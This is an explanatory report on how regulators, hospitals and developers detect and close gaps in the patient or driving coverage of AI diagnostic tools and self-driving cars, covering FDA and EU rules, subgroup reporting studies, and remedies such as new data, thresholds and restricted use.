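A hospital can monitor a diagnostic tool by tracking how often it flags patients. If a tool normally flags 100 of 1,000 X-rays a month and a new scanner cuts that to 50, the change will stand out within a month. But if only 40 of those X-rays come from one group of patients, a drop from four flags to two could easily be chance, and it might take about half a year for the change to become clear. This method is much better at finding drift than at finding a coverage gap that was there from the start, because a tool that has always missed disease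 in that group will show no change in how often it flags them.

To find misses, the hospital has to recheck patients the tool has cleared. Suppose it clears 900 patients a month and four of them have cancer. If a radiologist rereads a random 100 of those X-rays and spots every cancer, she will find a missed one about every two months. If one group accounts for a quarter of the misses, she will find one from that group about every nine months. Linking the tool's results to later cancer diagnoses would catch more, but only after the delay that makes these errors hard to notice.

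Little published evidence shows what routine hospital monitoring catches. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). In November it said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals (Health Data Management, 2026, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*), but it was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide beforehand how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

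Hospitals can find out what happened to their patients but usually can't inspect the diagnostic model, while manufacturers know the model but may never learn that a patient it cleared was ill. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to make manufacturers responsible for the performance of devices based on generative AI, arguing that manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate them. Under Section 522, the FDA can already order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device after release. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes closer checks on AI devices when there are objective concerns about their output. Missed diagnoses would lead to these checks only if someone noticed enough of them to raise a concern.

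## What must makers show regulators and health services?

In the US, a company needs FDA authorisation to sell a diagnostic tool but can put a self-driving car on the road without federal approval. No general US rule in either sector requires representative training data. The EU has passed such a rule for high-risk AI, but it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and cars come under vehicle law instead. Existing binding duties are narrow. One of the clearest, in force since April 2026, covers a single type of skin cancer device.

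### How the FDA authorises a diagnostic tool

US law divides medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and accurate labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.

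Most AI diagnostic tools are in class II and reach the market through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low to moderate, the manufacturer can request De Novo classification, which creates a new device type with its own special controls.

The predicate doesn't have to use AI, as long as both products have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Comparing a new product with a predicate can let a coverage gap persist from one to the next. If nobody tested the predicate on children, a new tool could match it without any evidence on children, unless the special controls or an FDA reviewer required it.

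The main document on AI is the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). The agency recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, including by race, ethnicity, sex and age. As a first step against bias, it wants manufacturers to ensure that "the validation data sufficiently represents" the intended patients, as quoted by MedTech Dive. The FDA uses "validation" to mean testing a finished device, so this request is about test data. It also suggests that manufacturers set out the key facts about each model in a short document called a model card.

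The FDA's draft guidance is not binding, and a final version would not be either. Every page of the draft is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". In FDA guidance, "should" means suggested but not required, and a company can choose another approach that satisfies the law. The recommendations still have some influence, because a reviewer can ask for subgroup results, and a company with no good answer may have trouble showing that its device works.

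The guidance is still a draft almost two years later. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, for documents it would publish if resources allowed. In October 2026, the agency moved it to the top tier of its priorities for the next 12 months. That tier also includes a first draft of advice on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

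International principles don't bind manufacturers either. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine learning practice, and an international forum of device regulators issued its own version in January 2025. Under these principles, study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients, and test data should be independent of the training data.

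### A binding rule for one type of skin device

Special controls are binding, and the FDA's *Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices for Melanoma Detection and Electrical Impedance Spectrometers* (2026) shows how they can set requirements for data. The order, effective April 24, 2026, applies to software-aided devices that help physicians trained in skin cancer assess suspicious lesions. It moved these devices from class III to class II, so new ones can use the quicker 510(k) process.

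In exchange, the FDA requires manufacturers to test their device on patients who represent the intended population in age, body site and skin phototype. The label must describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm and disclose any groups in which the device may underperform or has not been validated. Manufacturers must also collect data after release, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence makes this unnecessary.

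Several of these conditions came from an advisory panel that met in July 2022. The panel warned that devices might perform differently in different populations, and the FDA agreed that bias in the training, tuning or validation data could cause this. But most of the panel's members thought there wasn't yet enough information to write adequate controls, and several opposed the move to class II. The FDA went ahead, relying on published research, incident reports and the file for MelaFind, a device it had approved in 2011. It expects the change to encourage more manufacturers to develop such devices.

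The panel wanted companies to study every skin type, but with some flexibility for groups in which skin cancer is rare. A company might, for example, do part of the testing after release. The rule's effect will therefore depend on how many patients of each skin type the FDA expects companies to study.

### What makers disclose

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it authorises. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) read the summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and 81.6% didn't give their ages. Fewer than half contained detailed performance results. A company may have sent the FDA more than the summary shows, but a hospital choosing a tool sees only what is public.

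Published studies fill in some of what the summaries omit. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products on outside patients. Of these, 392 gave patient numbers by at least one of sex, age, and race or ethnicity. Only 77 also gave the product's results for those groups. The table shows the breakdown.

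| Characteristic | Studies giving patient numbers per group | Studies giving numbers and results per group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (excluding single-sex studies) | 366 of 453 | 59 |
| Age | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |

The 77 studies cover 52 products, and the other 200 have no studies of this kind. Even the most studied product, a chest X-ray tool called Lunit Insight CXR, had subgroup results in only 16 of its 34 studies.

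Reporting of subgroup results hasn't clearly improved with time. The odds that a study included them rose by about 4% a year, but the margin of error ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were no less likely to include them than other studies, so commercial secrecy can't be the whole explanation for leaving them out.

Walston and colleagues calculate how poorly a diagnostic tool could perform for a subgroup, given its overall sensitivity. Their example is a tool with a sensitivity of 84%, tested on patients, 47% of them women. Out of 1,000 people with the disease, the tool misses 160. If all 160 were among the 470 women, its sensitivity for women would be 66%. If Asian patients made up 14% of those with the disease, the tool could miss all 140 of them and still reach 84% overall. These are worst cases, not estimates, but a buyer can't rule them out without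 subgroup results.

Publishing more results would help only where studies are large enough. Walston and colleagues checked 21 datasets from studies of tuberculosis tools and found that 14 were probably too small to compare men with women. One had 1,232 patients, about a tenth of whom had tuberculosis, but the comparison would have needed around 2,800 patients. Comparisons between ethnic groups would usually need even more patients, because some groups are much smaller.

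Japan has a gap in disclosure too, as Europe and the US do. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the documents of 20 products approved in Japan and found none with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three reported results by equipment manufacturer. One of these, a tool for finding lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon ones. A hospital can use such figures directly because it knows which scanner it owns.

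### Two skin cancer tools authorised with a known gap

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a skin lesion and analyses the light reflected back. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 through the De Novo process (FDA, 2024). It helps physicians without training in skin cancer decide whether to refer patients aged 40 or over to a dermatologist. Doctors use it as a second check on lesions they already find suspicious, and its manufacturer, also called DermaSensor, warns against using it for screening.

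In the main study, the device caught 96% of 224 skin cancers in more than 1,000 patients at 22 centres, according to OncoTherapy Network's *FDA Clears Non-Invasive AI Device for Skin Cancer Detection*. The article also cites 2023 findings in which 72% of patients had Fitzpatrick skin types I to III and 28% had darker skin.

But that 28% is a share of patients, and how precisely sensitivity can be measured depends on the number of cancers. Skin cancer is much rarer in people with dark skin, so their share of the cancers was probably far lower. Suppose that 11 of the 224 cancers were on darker skin and the device caught ten of them. Its measured sensitivity for that group would be 91%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%.

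The evidence is thinner for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. In a separate study, DermaSensor caught 42 of 44 melanomas, according to Dermatology Times' *FDA Clears DermaSensor Device for Skin Cancer Detection*. Its specificity was 32.5%, so it also flagged about two thirds of the lesions that weren't melanoma. With only 44 melanomas across all skin types, the study could not have measured sensitivity on dark skin precisely.

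The FDA required DermaSensor to test its device further after release in groups that represent the US population, including groups that had few melanomas in the earlier studies. It did not restrict the device to patients with light skin. It is unclear whether the company has finished the further testing.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use, considered a similar question in 2025 when it assessed DERM. This software, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions. Hospitals use it to sort patients whose family doctors have referred them urgently with suspected skin cancer. DERM can clear some patients without a dermatologist looking at their images, so a cancer it misses could do more harm than one missed by DermaSensor, where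 a physician makes every decision.

NICE accepted DERM for use in the NHS for three years, on condition that hospitals collect more evidence. One open question was how well DERM works on black and brown skin. NICE is due to review the evidence around 2028.

Both decisions allowed the product into use before much of the evidence on dark skin had been collected. If regulators had instead limited the tools to light skin, patients with dark skin would have kept the existing service, in which doctors also miss more cancers on dark skin, and the companies would have had less chance to collect the missing data. But the compromise depends on good follow-up. Until the results arrive, doctors have to rely on an overall sensitivity figure that comes mostly from patients with lighter skin.

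### Self-certification of cars in the US

US car manufacturers certify that each of their vehicles meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and they don't have to wait for NHTSA to agree. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and air bags. None of them requires manufacturers to disclose or justify their training data.

For example, on September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had told NHTSA that the cars complied with all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into the process and technical data behind that declaration, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). It is asking, among other things, how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to a car like this. The inquiry therefore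 began only when the cars were already carrying passengers, and its stated subject is compliance with the equipment standards, not the software's ability to recognise a child.

NHTSA's main power over driving software is its authority over defects, meaning faults that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. The table shows the stages an inquiry can go through, with examples from earlier sections.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
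|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA gathers information about a possible defect | Waymo and school buses, October 2025 |
| Engineering analysis | NHTSA studies the problem in more depth and may ask for a recall | Tesla in glare, fog and dust, March 2026 |
| Recall | The manufacturer reports the defect and corrects it | Waymo and school buses, December 2025 |
| Recall query | NHTSA examines whether the correction was adequate | Waymo and school buses, November 2026 |

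A manufacturer can file a recall at any point, as Waymo did while the school bus case was still a preliminary evaluation. If a manufacturer refuses to recall, NHTSA can make a formal finding of a defect and order a recall, which the company can fight in court. Most companies recall voluntarily before NHTSA takes these steps.

Under this system, a coverage gap isn't a violation in itself, and NHTSA must first find a risk on the road. Once it opens an inquiry, though, it can demand almost any relevant document. In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, it asked how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust. Manufacturers don't have to answer any question that detailed about training data before release.

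California requires companies to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before they test with a safety driver, test without one, or deploy cars to the public, with a separate permit for each. A company applying for deployment has to define the car's ODD and certify that it has tested the car there and considers it safe. Robotaxi companies also need a licence from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The state can withdraw or restrict a permit, as the DMV did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. However, the certification still rests largely on the company's own judgement of its testing.

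### The EU's rule on representative data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is the most direct legal requirement for representative data. It requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting of use. Developers must also check for biases and identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance.

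Much diagnostic software will count as high-risk because EU device law already requires an independent body to assess it. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The same duties apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses outside product law, such as some in hiring and education.

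Products already on the market get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This could discourage companies from fixing known gaps in their data, because they could go on selling the old tool as it is but might have to bring the whole product into line with the Act if they retrained the model on more patients. The effect will depend heavily on whether retraining counts as a significant design change, because diagnostic software is often updated.

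Article 10 may also apply only in part. The July amendment requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law and other product rules already give equal or better protection. The Commission can then limit the overlapping duties in the AI Act, including those on data, but it can't lower the overall level of protection.

Another change removes an obstacle to subgroup audits. A developer can't test for racial gaps without knowing patients' race, but EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. The amended Act lets developers of high-risk systems use it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include keeping it highly secure and deleting it later. It gives a similar permission to organisations that use these systems, which could include a hospital checking a tool on its own patients, but doesn't require them to use that permission.

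Almost none of this applies directly to cars. Vehicle law is listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and only a few articles of the Act apply to products covered by that section. The EU already requires each vehicle type to be approved before sale, and lawmakers preferred to add AI requirements to that process rather than create a second one. According to the July regulation, which gives no date for cars, the sectoral laws will "in due course" include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, among them the one on representative data.

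### The UN regulations and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UN rules for fully autonomous driving, adopted on June 24, 2026, rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to release. Sidley contrasts this with setting one performance figure that every vehicle must meet. The manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

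To support that argument, manufacturers need a safety management system, a way to monitor and report on vehicles in use, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. These requirements come from one of the two texts that the forum adopted, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The other text, UN Regulation 185, governs the approval of cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

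The forum adopted two texts because countries regulate cars differently. Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, including EU members, Britain and Japan. The technical regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the US, but each country must write it into its own law before it becomes binding there. UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so Regulation 185 should start to apply around the beginning of 2027.

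A safety case could expose a coverage gap if the assessor asks the right question. A manufacturer whose ODD includes night-time rain would have to explain how it knows the car can handle those conditions, and its explanation would be weak if it had recorded very little driving in them. How well this method works depends on the assessor's skill and access to the company's evidence. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

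US federal policy may move in the same direction. In early 2026 a House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, proposed requiring developers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a vehicle can legally drive itself on the road. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it can commit a criminal offence by withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

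The British standard is demanding, but it applies to driving overall. The scheme could miss a weakness in detecting children, for example, unless the detailed rules require results for each type of road user.

### Should the duties be stricter?

Walston and colleagues found little sign that voluntary disclosure is improving, which is the first argument for stricter duties. They describe a circle in which regulators lack the data to write rules and companies produce little data because no rule requires it. Some of the missing results would be cheap to provide because researchers have already paid for the data. More than 300 of the studies they reviewed had counted patients by sex, age or ethnicity but didn't publish results for each group.

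Rules for cars would have a different benefit, which is to help investigators find out whether training data caused a failure. Waymo left the cause blank on several recall forms, and outsiders have no other way to find out whether the data was at fault. NHTSA can ask, but it usually does so after something has gone wrong. If makers had to record the number of training and test examples for each condition in the ODD, that information would at least exist when investigators needed it.

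The main objections to these requirements are cost and delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that are too strict or too lax could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the problem is real for rare conditions. Measuring a sensitivity of 95% to within five percentage points takes about 73 cancer cases. Melanoma is more than 20 times as common in white Americans as in Black Americans, so a study that found 73 melanomas among white patients would find only three or four among the same number of Black patients. A strict requirement for proof in every group before release could therefore keep a helpful tool from patients for years, including those the requirement was meant to protect.

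A rule about the make-up of training data could also regulate the wrong thing. As earlier sections described, a group's share of the data is a poor guide to how well a model works for that group, and balancing chest X-ray data by race changed little. A tool that met a quota could still work much worse for some groups, while one that worked equally well for everyone could fail it. For cars, requiring data to match real driving would do little to help them handle floods or closed lanes.

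These objections count much less against a rule that companies must publish test results for each group, with the number of cases and the margin of error, but need not prove equal performance before release. A doctor could then see, for instance, that a tool's sensitivity on dark skin was measured on 11 cancers, and decide how far to trust it. The FDA's 2026 order on skin devices comes close to this, because it requires testing across skin types and a label naming the groups for which the device hasn't been validated.

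Test results may also be easier to obtain than facts about training data. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Many such devices will be built on a general-purpose model from another company, and the device maker may not know which patients' data, if any, that model was trained on. The maker can still test the finished device on patients it chooses.

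## What can be done about a known gap?

Collecting the missing cases can close a gap, but only if developers have correctly identified what is missing. In the meantime, they can lower the system's decision threshold, generate artificial examples or keep the system away from cases it handles badly, though each option has drawbacks. They can also leave the gap alone on the grounds that the system does well on average, which is the argument Waymo usually gives its critics.

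### Collecting the missing cases

Daneshjou and colleagues changed the results of two skin cancer models described earlier, DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model, by fine-tuning them on just a few hundred well-chosen photographs. The photographs came from the Stanford collection that had exposed the models' weakness on dark skin. The table shows each model's area under the curve before and after fine-tuning.

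| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The gap disappeared without reducing performance on light skin. The team had also tried training methods designed to make DeepDerm fairer without the new photographs, but these did not narrow the gap, which suggests the original data lacked something the models needed.

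The improvement may not have come from skin tone alone. The new photographs also added uncommon diseases and images from the clinics' smartphone cameras to the training data, and the HAM10000 model had previously trained only on magnified images. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) replicated the improvement and also found that models did better when a lesion's colour contrasted more with the surrounding skin. Fine-tuning on diverse images narrowed that gap too.

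In training data for skin diagnosis, a shortage of some diseases may matter more than a shortage of some skin tones. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a skin disease model on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model's top three suggestions included the right diagnosis for 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% photographed by patients. Its errors were associated with particular conditions, not with patients' demographics. Extra training data for rarer conditions raised accuracy to between 83% and 86%, and retraining only the model's final layer worked as well as retraining all of it.

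*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with public data. A model trained on skin cancer images had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each category) of 0.62 on familiar kinds of lesion. It scored only 0.21 on seven broad categories of mostly non-cancerous conditions, where guessing would score about 0.14. The differences between skin tones were smaller, at 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and didn't consistently favour light skin. But the study had only 55 to 77 test images per skin-tone group, so it could easily have missed a consistent gap.

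Models already trained on a wide range of skin images scored about 0.4 on the unfamiliar conditions after training on ten labelled examples per category, and using all the training examples did no better. This requires few labels, but a score of 0.4 is still poor, and the cancer model didn't improve at all. If a model misses eczema on dark skin, collecting more images of melanoma on dark skin may not fix the problem.

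Collecting data is expensive, so it helps to know beforehand whether more data will reduce a gap. AEquity, a method described in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025), is meant to predict this from a small sample. For chest X-rays, the researchers took 1,024 images, half from Black patients and half from white patients. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the diagnostic model's internal features, using more and more images, and estimated from the resulting curve how many examples each group needs. They then repeated this for the two groups together. If the combined data is no harder to learn than each group's data separately, the recommendation is to collect equally from both groups. If it is harder, the recommendation is to prioritize collecting data from the group that is more difficult to learn.

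Following these recommendations cut the gap in area under the curve between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. For atelectasis, the gap shrank because the score for Black patients rose from 0.64 to 0.69 while the score for white patients hardly changed. But a gap can also shrink when results get worse for everyone. For consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, both groups' scores fell by about 0.04, and the paper still reports a 29% reduction in bias. The gains were smaller with a stronger model, where Black patients' score for pneumonia rose from 0.771 to 0.784 and their score for a collapsed lung fell from 0.744 to 0.737.

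AEquity can also point to a bad label, which more data wouldn't fix. Predicted healthcare costs are a misleading measure of need because the health system has historically spent less on Black patients. Among patients labelled high-risk by cost, the method found a clear difference between Black and white patients. The difference disappeared when the researchers labelled patients by their number of chronic conditions instead.

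Driving companies also collect missing cases. Waymo did this with the borrowed school buses in Austin, but it has published no before-and-after result from that session.

### Changing the training or the threshold

Developers who can't get more data can make better use of what they have. Reweighting, described earlier, counts scarce examples more heavily. A stronger version, called GroupDRO, trains for the worst-off group. Ordinary training minimises the average error, while GroupDRO minimises

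the largest of (error on group A, error on group B, …)

In the earlier example, with a 4% error on group A and 20% on group B, GroupDRO would concentrate training on group B until that group's error was no longer the larger. But the model could memorise the few examples it has from group B, in which case its training error would fall but it would do no better on new patients.

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on rare chest X-ray findings, using five from the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR and 13 from the Boston collection. The table shows how many cases per 100 each method missed, averaged over the rare findings.

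| Method | Missed, VinDr-CXR | Missed, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 85.9 |
| GroupDRO | 54.0 | 88.8 |
| Reweighting by finding and patient group | 47.1 | 86.6 |
| The same reweighted model with new thresholds | 26.9 | 74.1 |

In Boston, neither change to the training helped. The new thresholds helped in both places, without changing the model's scores. For each rare finding, the researchers used one threshold for all patients. They chose the one that caught the most cases in the worst-off group, provided that at least 5% of the alerts were correct on the tuning data.

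The drawback is many more false alarms. On VinDr-CXR, alerts for rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays. The 1,500 test images contained only 56 cases of these findings, so more than 90% of the roughly 580 alerts must have been false. A stricter tuning rule, which required 10% of alerts to be correct, gave a better balance, with 18.2 alerts per 100 X-rays and 31.3% of cases missed. In Boston, the stricter rule barely increased alerts, from 6.4 to 7.1 per 100 X-rays, but the model still missed 81% of cases.

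The VinDr-CXR figures are also less reliable than they appear. Pham and colleagues report miss rates of 15.7% for the worse-off sex and 13.3% for the worst-off age group, both below the overall rate of 26.9%. The worst group's miss rate can be lower than the overall rate only if the group figures leave out some cases. Only 49% of the test images had usable information about sex, and 69% had no age.

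Another option is to give each group its own threshold. As the earlier two-group example showed, this can equalise miss rates immediately, but the clinic has to know each patient's group and the developer needs enough cases from each group to set its threshold. Small groups most need their own thresholds, but theirs are the least reliable because they are based on few cases. For example, if a developer has 20 cancers from one group and sets the threshold so that 18 of them score above it, the tool seems to catch 90%, but its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%.

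### Making synthetic cases

Some events are too rare to collect in large numbers. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than five clips of trucks hauling large trees among hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. From behind, the branches hide nearly the whole truck. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found only 1% of these trucks in a test.

The researchers had built a model that generates video for all of a car's cameras, with matching lidar scans. They fine-tuned it on the few real clips, mixed half and half with ordinary driving so that it would still produce normal traffic. They generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks and added them to the detector's training data. The detector now found 69.7% of the trucks, and its score on ordinary objects didn't fall.

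Because the real clips stayed the same, this is good evidence that missing examples caused this research detector's failure. It is weaker evidence about how well the remedy would work on the road. The test had 99 labelled boxes, but they probably show the same few trucks repeatedly, because so few real clips were available. If these trucks closely resembled the ones the generator had learned from, the result would overstate how well the detector detects new trucks.

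In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried a broader set of difficult scenes. They added 47,553 samples from the CARLA simulator to 28,130 real ones from nuScenes. Night scenes made up 41% of the simulated data, compared with 12% of the real data, and the simulation included 13 kinds of dangerous event, such as jaywalking pedestrians. The table shows the average distance, in metres, between the model's planned path and the human driver's path in real scenes.

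| Simulated data added | Day | Night | Turns | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| Scenes in the same mix as nuScenes | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Mostly hard scenes | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The middle row is a control, and it shows that choosing the right scenes helped much more than simply adding simulated ones. The model also needed more information to learn from the simulated scenes, so Xiao and colleagues gave it a label marking each scene as real or simulated, along with the position and geometry of each camera.

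Without that help, an older model called VAD barely improved when trained on the same simulated scenes. Its distance from the human path at night fell only from 0.94 to 0.93 metres. But VAD started well ahead, so even after a 42% improvement at night, RoboTron-Sim was only 0.12 metres closer to the human path than VAD. The test was also open-loop, and a smaller distance from the human path doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

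Realism is a persistent problem with generated data. When Cheng and colleagues used a vision-language model to check generated objects against their reference pictures, 63% were rated as matching, compared with 87% of objects in real video. Zeng and Dong warn that generated driving scenes can drift or contain things that make no sense, and that better-looking images don't necessarily lead to safer driving. In medicine, a convincing but inaccurate image could teach a model the wrong signs of disease. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that image generators can underrepresent darker skin or produce skin images that are unreliable for diagnosis. A generator trained on very few images of melanoma on dark skin has the same gap as the diagnostic tool it is meant to help.

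Synthetic data also covers only what somebody thought to generate. Cheng and colleagues adapt their generator separately for each rare object, so a fleet's operator would have to discover that its cars miss tree-hauling trucks before it could generate synthetic examples of them.

### Narrowing the use

A company can also leave a gap unfilled and keep the system out of the situations it affects. Waymo did this when it restricted driving on flood-prone roads and freeways. Koopman argues that it should also have excluded stopped school buses from the cars' operational design domain (ODD) until it had fixed the problem. He suggests avoiding school bus stops at their scheduled times, tracking the buses' locations, or treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off.

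The first two suggestions have the advantage of relying on a timetable rather than the car's cameras. A limit works only if the car can detect when it has reached it, and a car that has trouble recognising a bus's signals can't rely on its cameras to stay away. Such limits reduce the number of trips the company can offer at busy times of day, and some passengers would have to travel another way.

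For diagnostic tools, the equivalent is to exclude some patients from the intended use. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) defend this in some cases, using breast cancer and melanoma as examples. They argue that a tool can harm patients from groups that were scarce in its training data, but that withholding it from everyone until it works equally well for all groups would cause avoidable deaths among patients it already serves well. They would therefore allow its use for some well-represented groups first, even if that temporarily excludes others.

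Vandersluis and Savulescu attach conditions to this. They want hospitals to be open with patients about what the tool's makers don't know, offer excluded groups additional services, and commit urgently to collecting the missing data. Regulation and, where necessary, public money should keep the delay short. Without such conditions, a company that can already sell to most patients has less reason to pay for a study of the rest.

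One objection is that exclusion can repeat older injustices. *Generalization*, a paper Vandersluis co-wrote, warns of this when the groups are defined by social rather than biological differences. Patients from marginalised groups are more likely to be missing from training data, so a rule that excludes anyone missing from the data will tend to exclude them again.

Excluding a group from a tool's use spares it the tool's errors but also denies it the benefits. Suppose a tool raises the share of melanomas that doctors catch from 80% to 90% on light skin and from 60% to 70% on dark skin. The tool is less accurate on dark skin, but withholding it there would mean ten more missed melanomas in every 100. If doctors alone instead caught 75% on dark skin and the tool lowered that to 70%, withholding it would mean five fewer missed melanomas in every 100. The decision to exclude a group should therefore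 depend on how the tool compares with the care those patients would otherwise get, not on how well it works for other patients.

The experiment by Groh and colleagues resembles the first case, because the AI suggestions helped primary care doctors with both light and dark skin, though not equally. Excluding dark-skinned patients would have widened the gap further. But a developer with only a few examples of melanoma on dark skin can't tell which case applies. That is a strong reason to limit the first use on dark-skinned patients to a closely monitored study, which protects them better than unrestricted use and, unlike exclusion, produces the missing data.

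### Is a good average enough?

Waymo defends continuing to operate despite known weaknesses by citing its overall record, such as 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million miles. In January 2026, after another school bus violation, the company made a similar argument to an Austin television station, saying its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human benchmarks.

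A difference that large is unlikely to be chance. But 220 million miles is too little to establish much about deaths. At the 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would kill only two or three people over that distance. The benchmark also covers human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones.

Koopman also argues that Waymo's total mileage is weak evidence about its current software, because Waymo built up most of it with earlier versions. He cites the school buses as proof that a capability can get worse from one version to the next. He rejects using an average to excuse a specific danger, since a human driver with a spotless record still has to stop for a school bus.

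Koopman's own standard is that, in any specific situation, a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. If it isn't, the company should keep the car out of that situation. Taken literally, this standard is nearly impossible to meet, because driving can be divided into thousands of situations and any system will do worse than a good driver in some of them. Koopman says he means clear-cut situations that a reasonable driver would have well under control, such as a stopped bus with flashing lights, and isn't asking for perfection.

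The two positions conflict in a hypothetical city where cars injure 100 pedestrians a year when all drivers are human. Robotaxis would reduce the total to 44, but more children would be hurt because robotaxis handle school drop-off and pick-up badly. The table also shows the result if human drivers take over near schools at those times.

| | Adults injured | Children injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
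| Human drivers everywhere | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Robotaxis everywhere | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Robotaxis, except near schools at drop-off and pick-up | 34 | 8 | 42 |

Waymo's argument is a good reason to prefer the second row to the first, because banning the cars to protect four children would leave 60 more adults injured. But it doesn't support choosing the second row over the third. Near schools at those times, the robotaxis injure 13 people (two adults and 11 children), while human drivers injure 11 (six adults and five children). So even a company that cares only about total injuries should withdraw the cars from those streets.

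The two positions conflict only when the robotaxis reduce total injuries in the same place where they injure more children. Suppose human drivers near schools injure 12 adults instead of six, and robotaxis four instead of two, with the citywide totals for both unchanged. Withdrawing the robotaxis would then spare six children but injure eight more adults, raising the total from 44 to 46. Koopman's standard still supports withdrawing them if a careful driver would have avoided hitting the children, but someone who counts every injury equally would keep them running.

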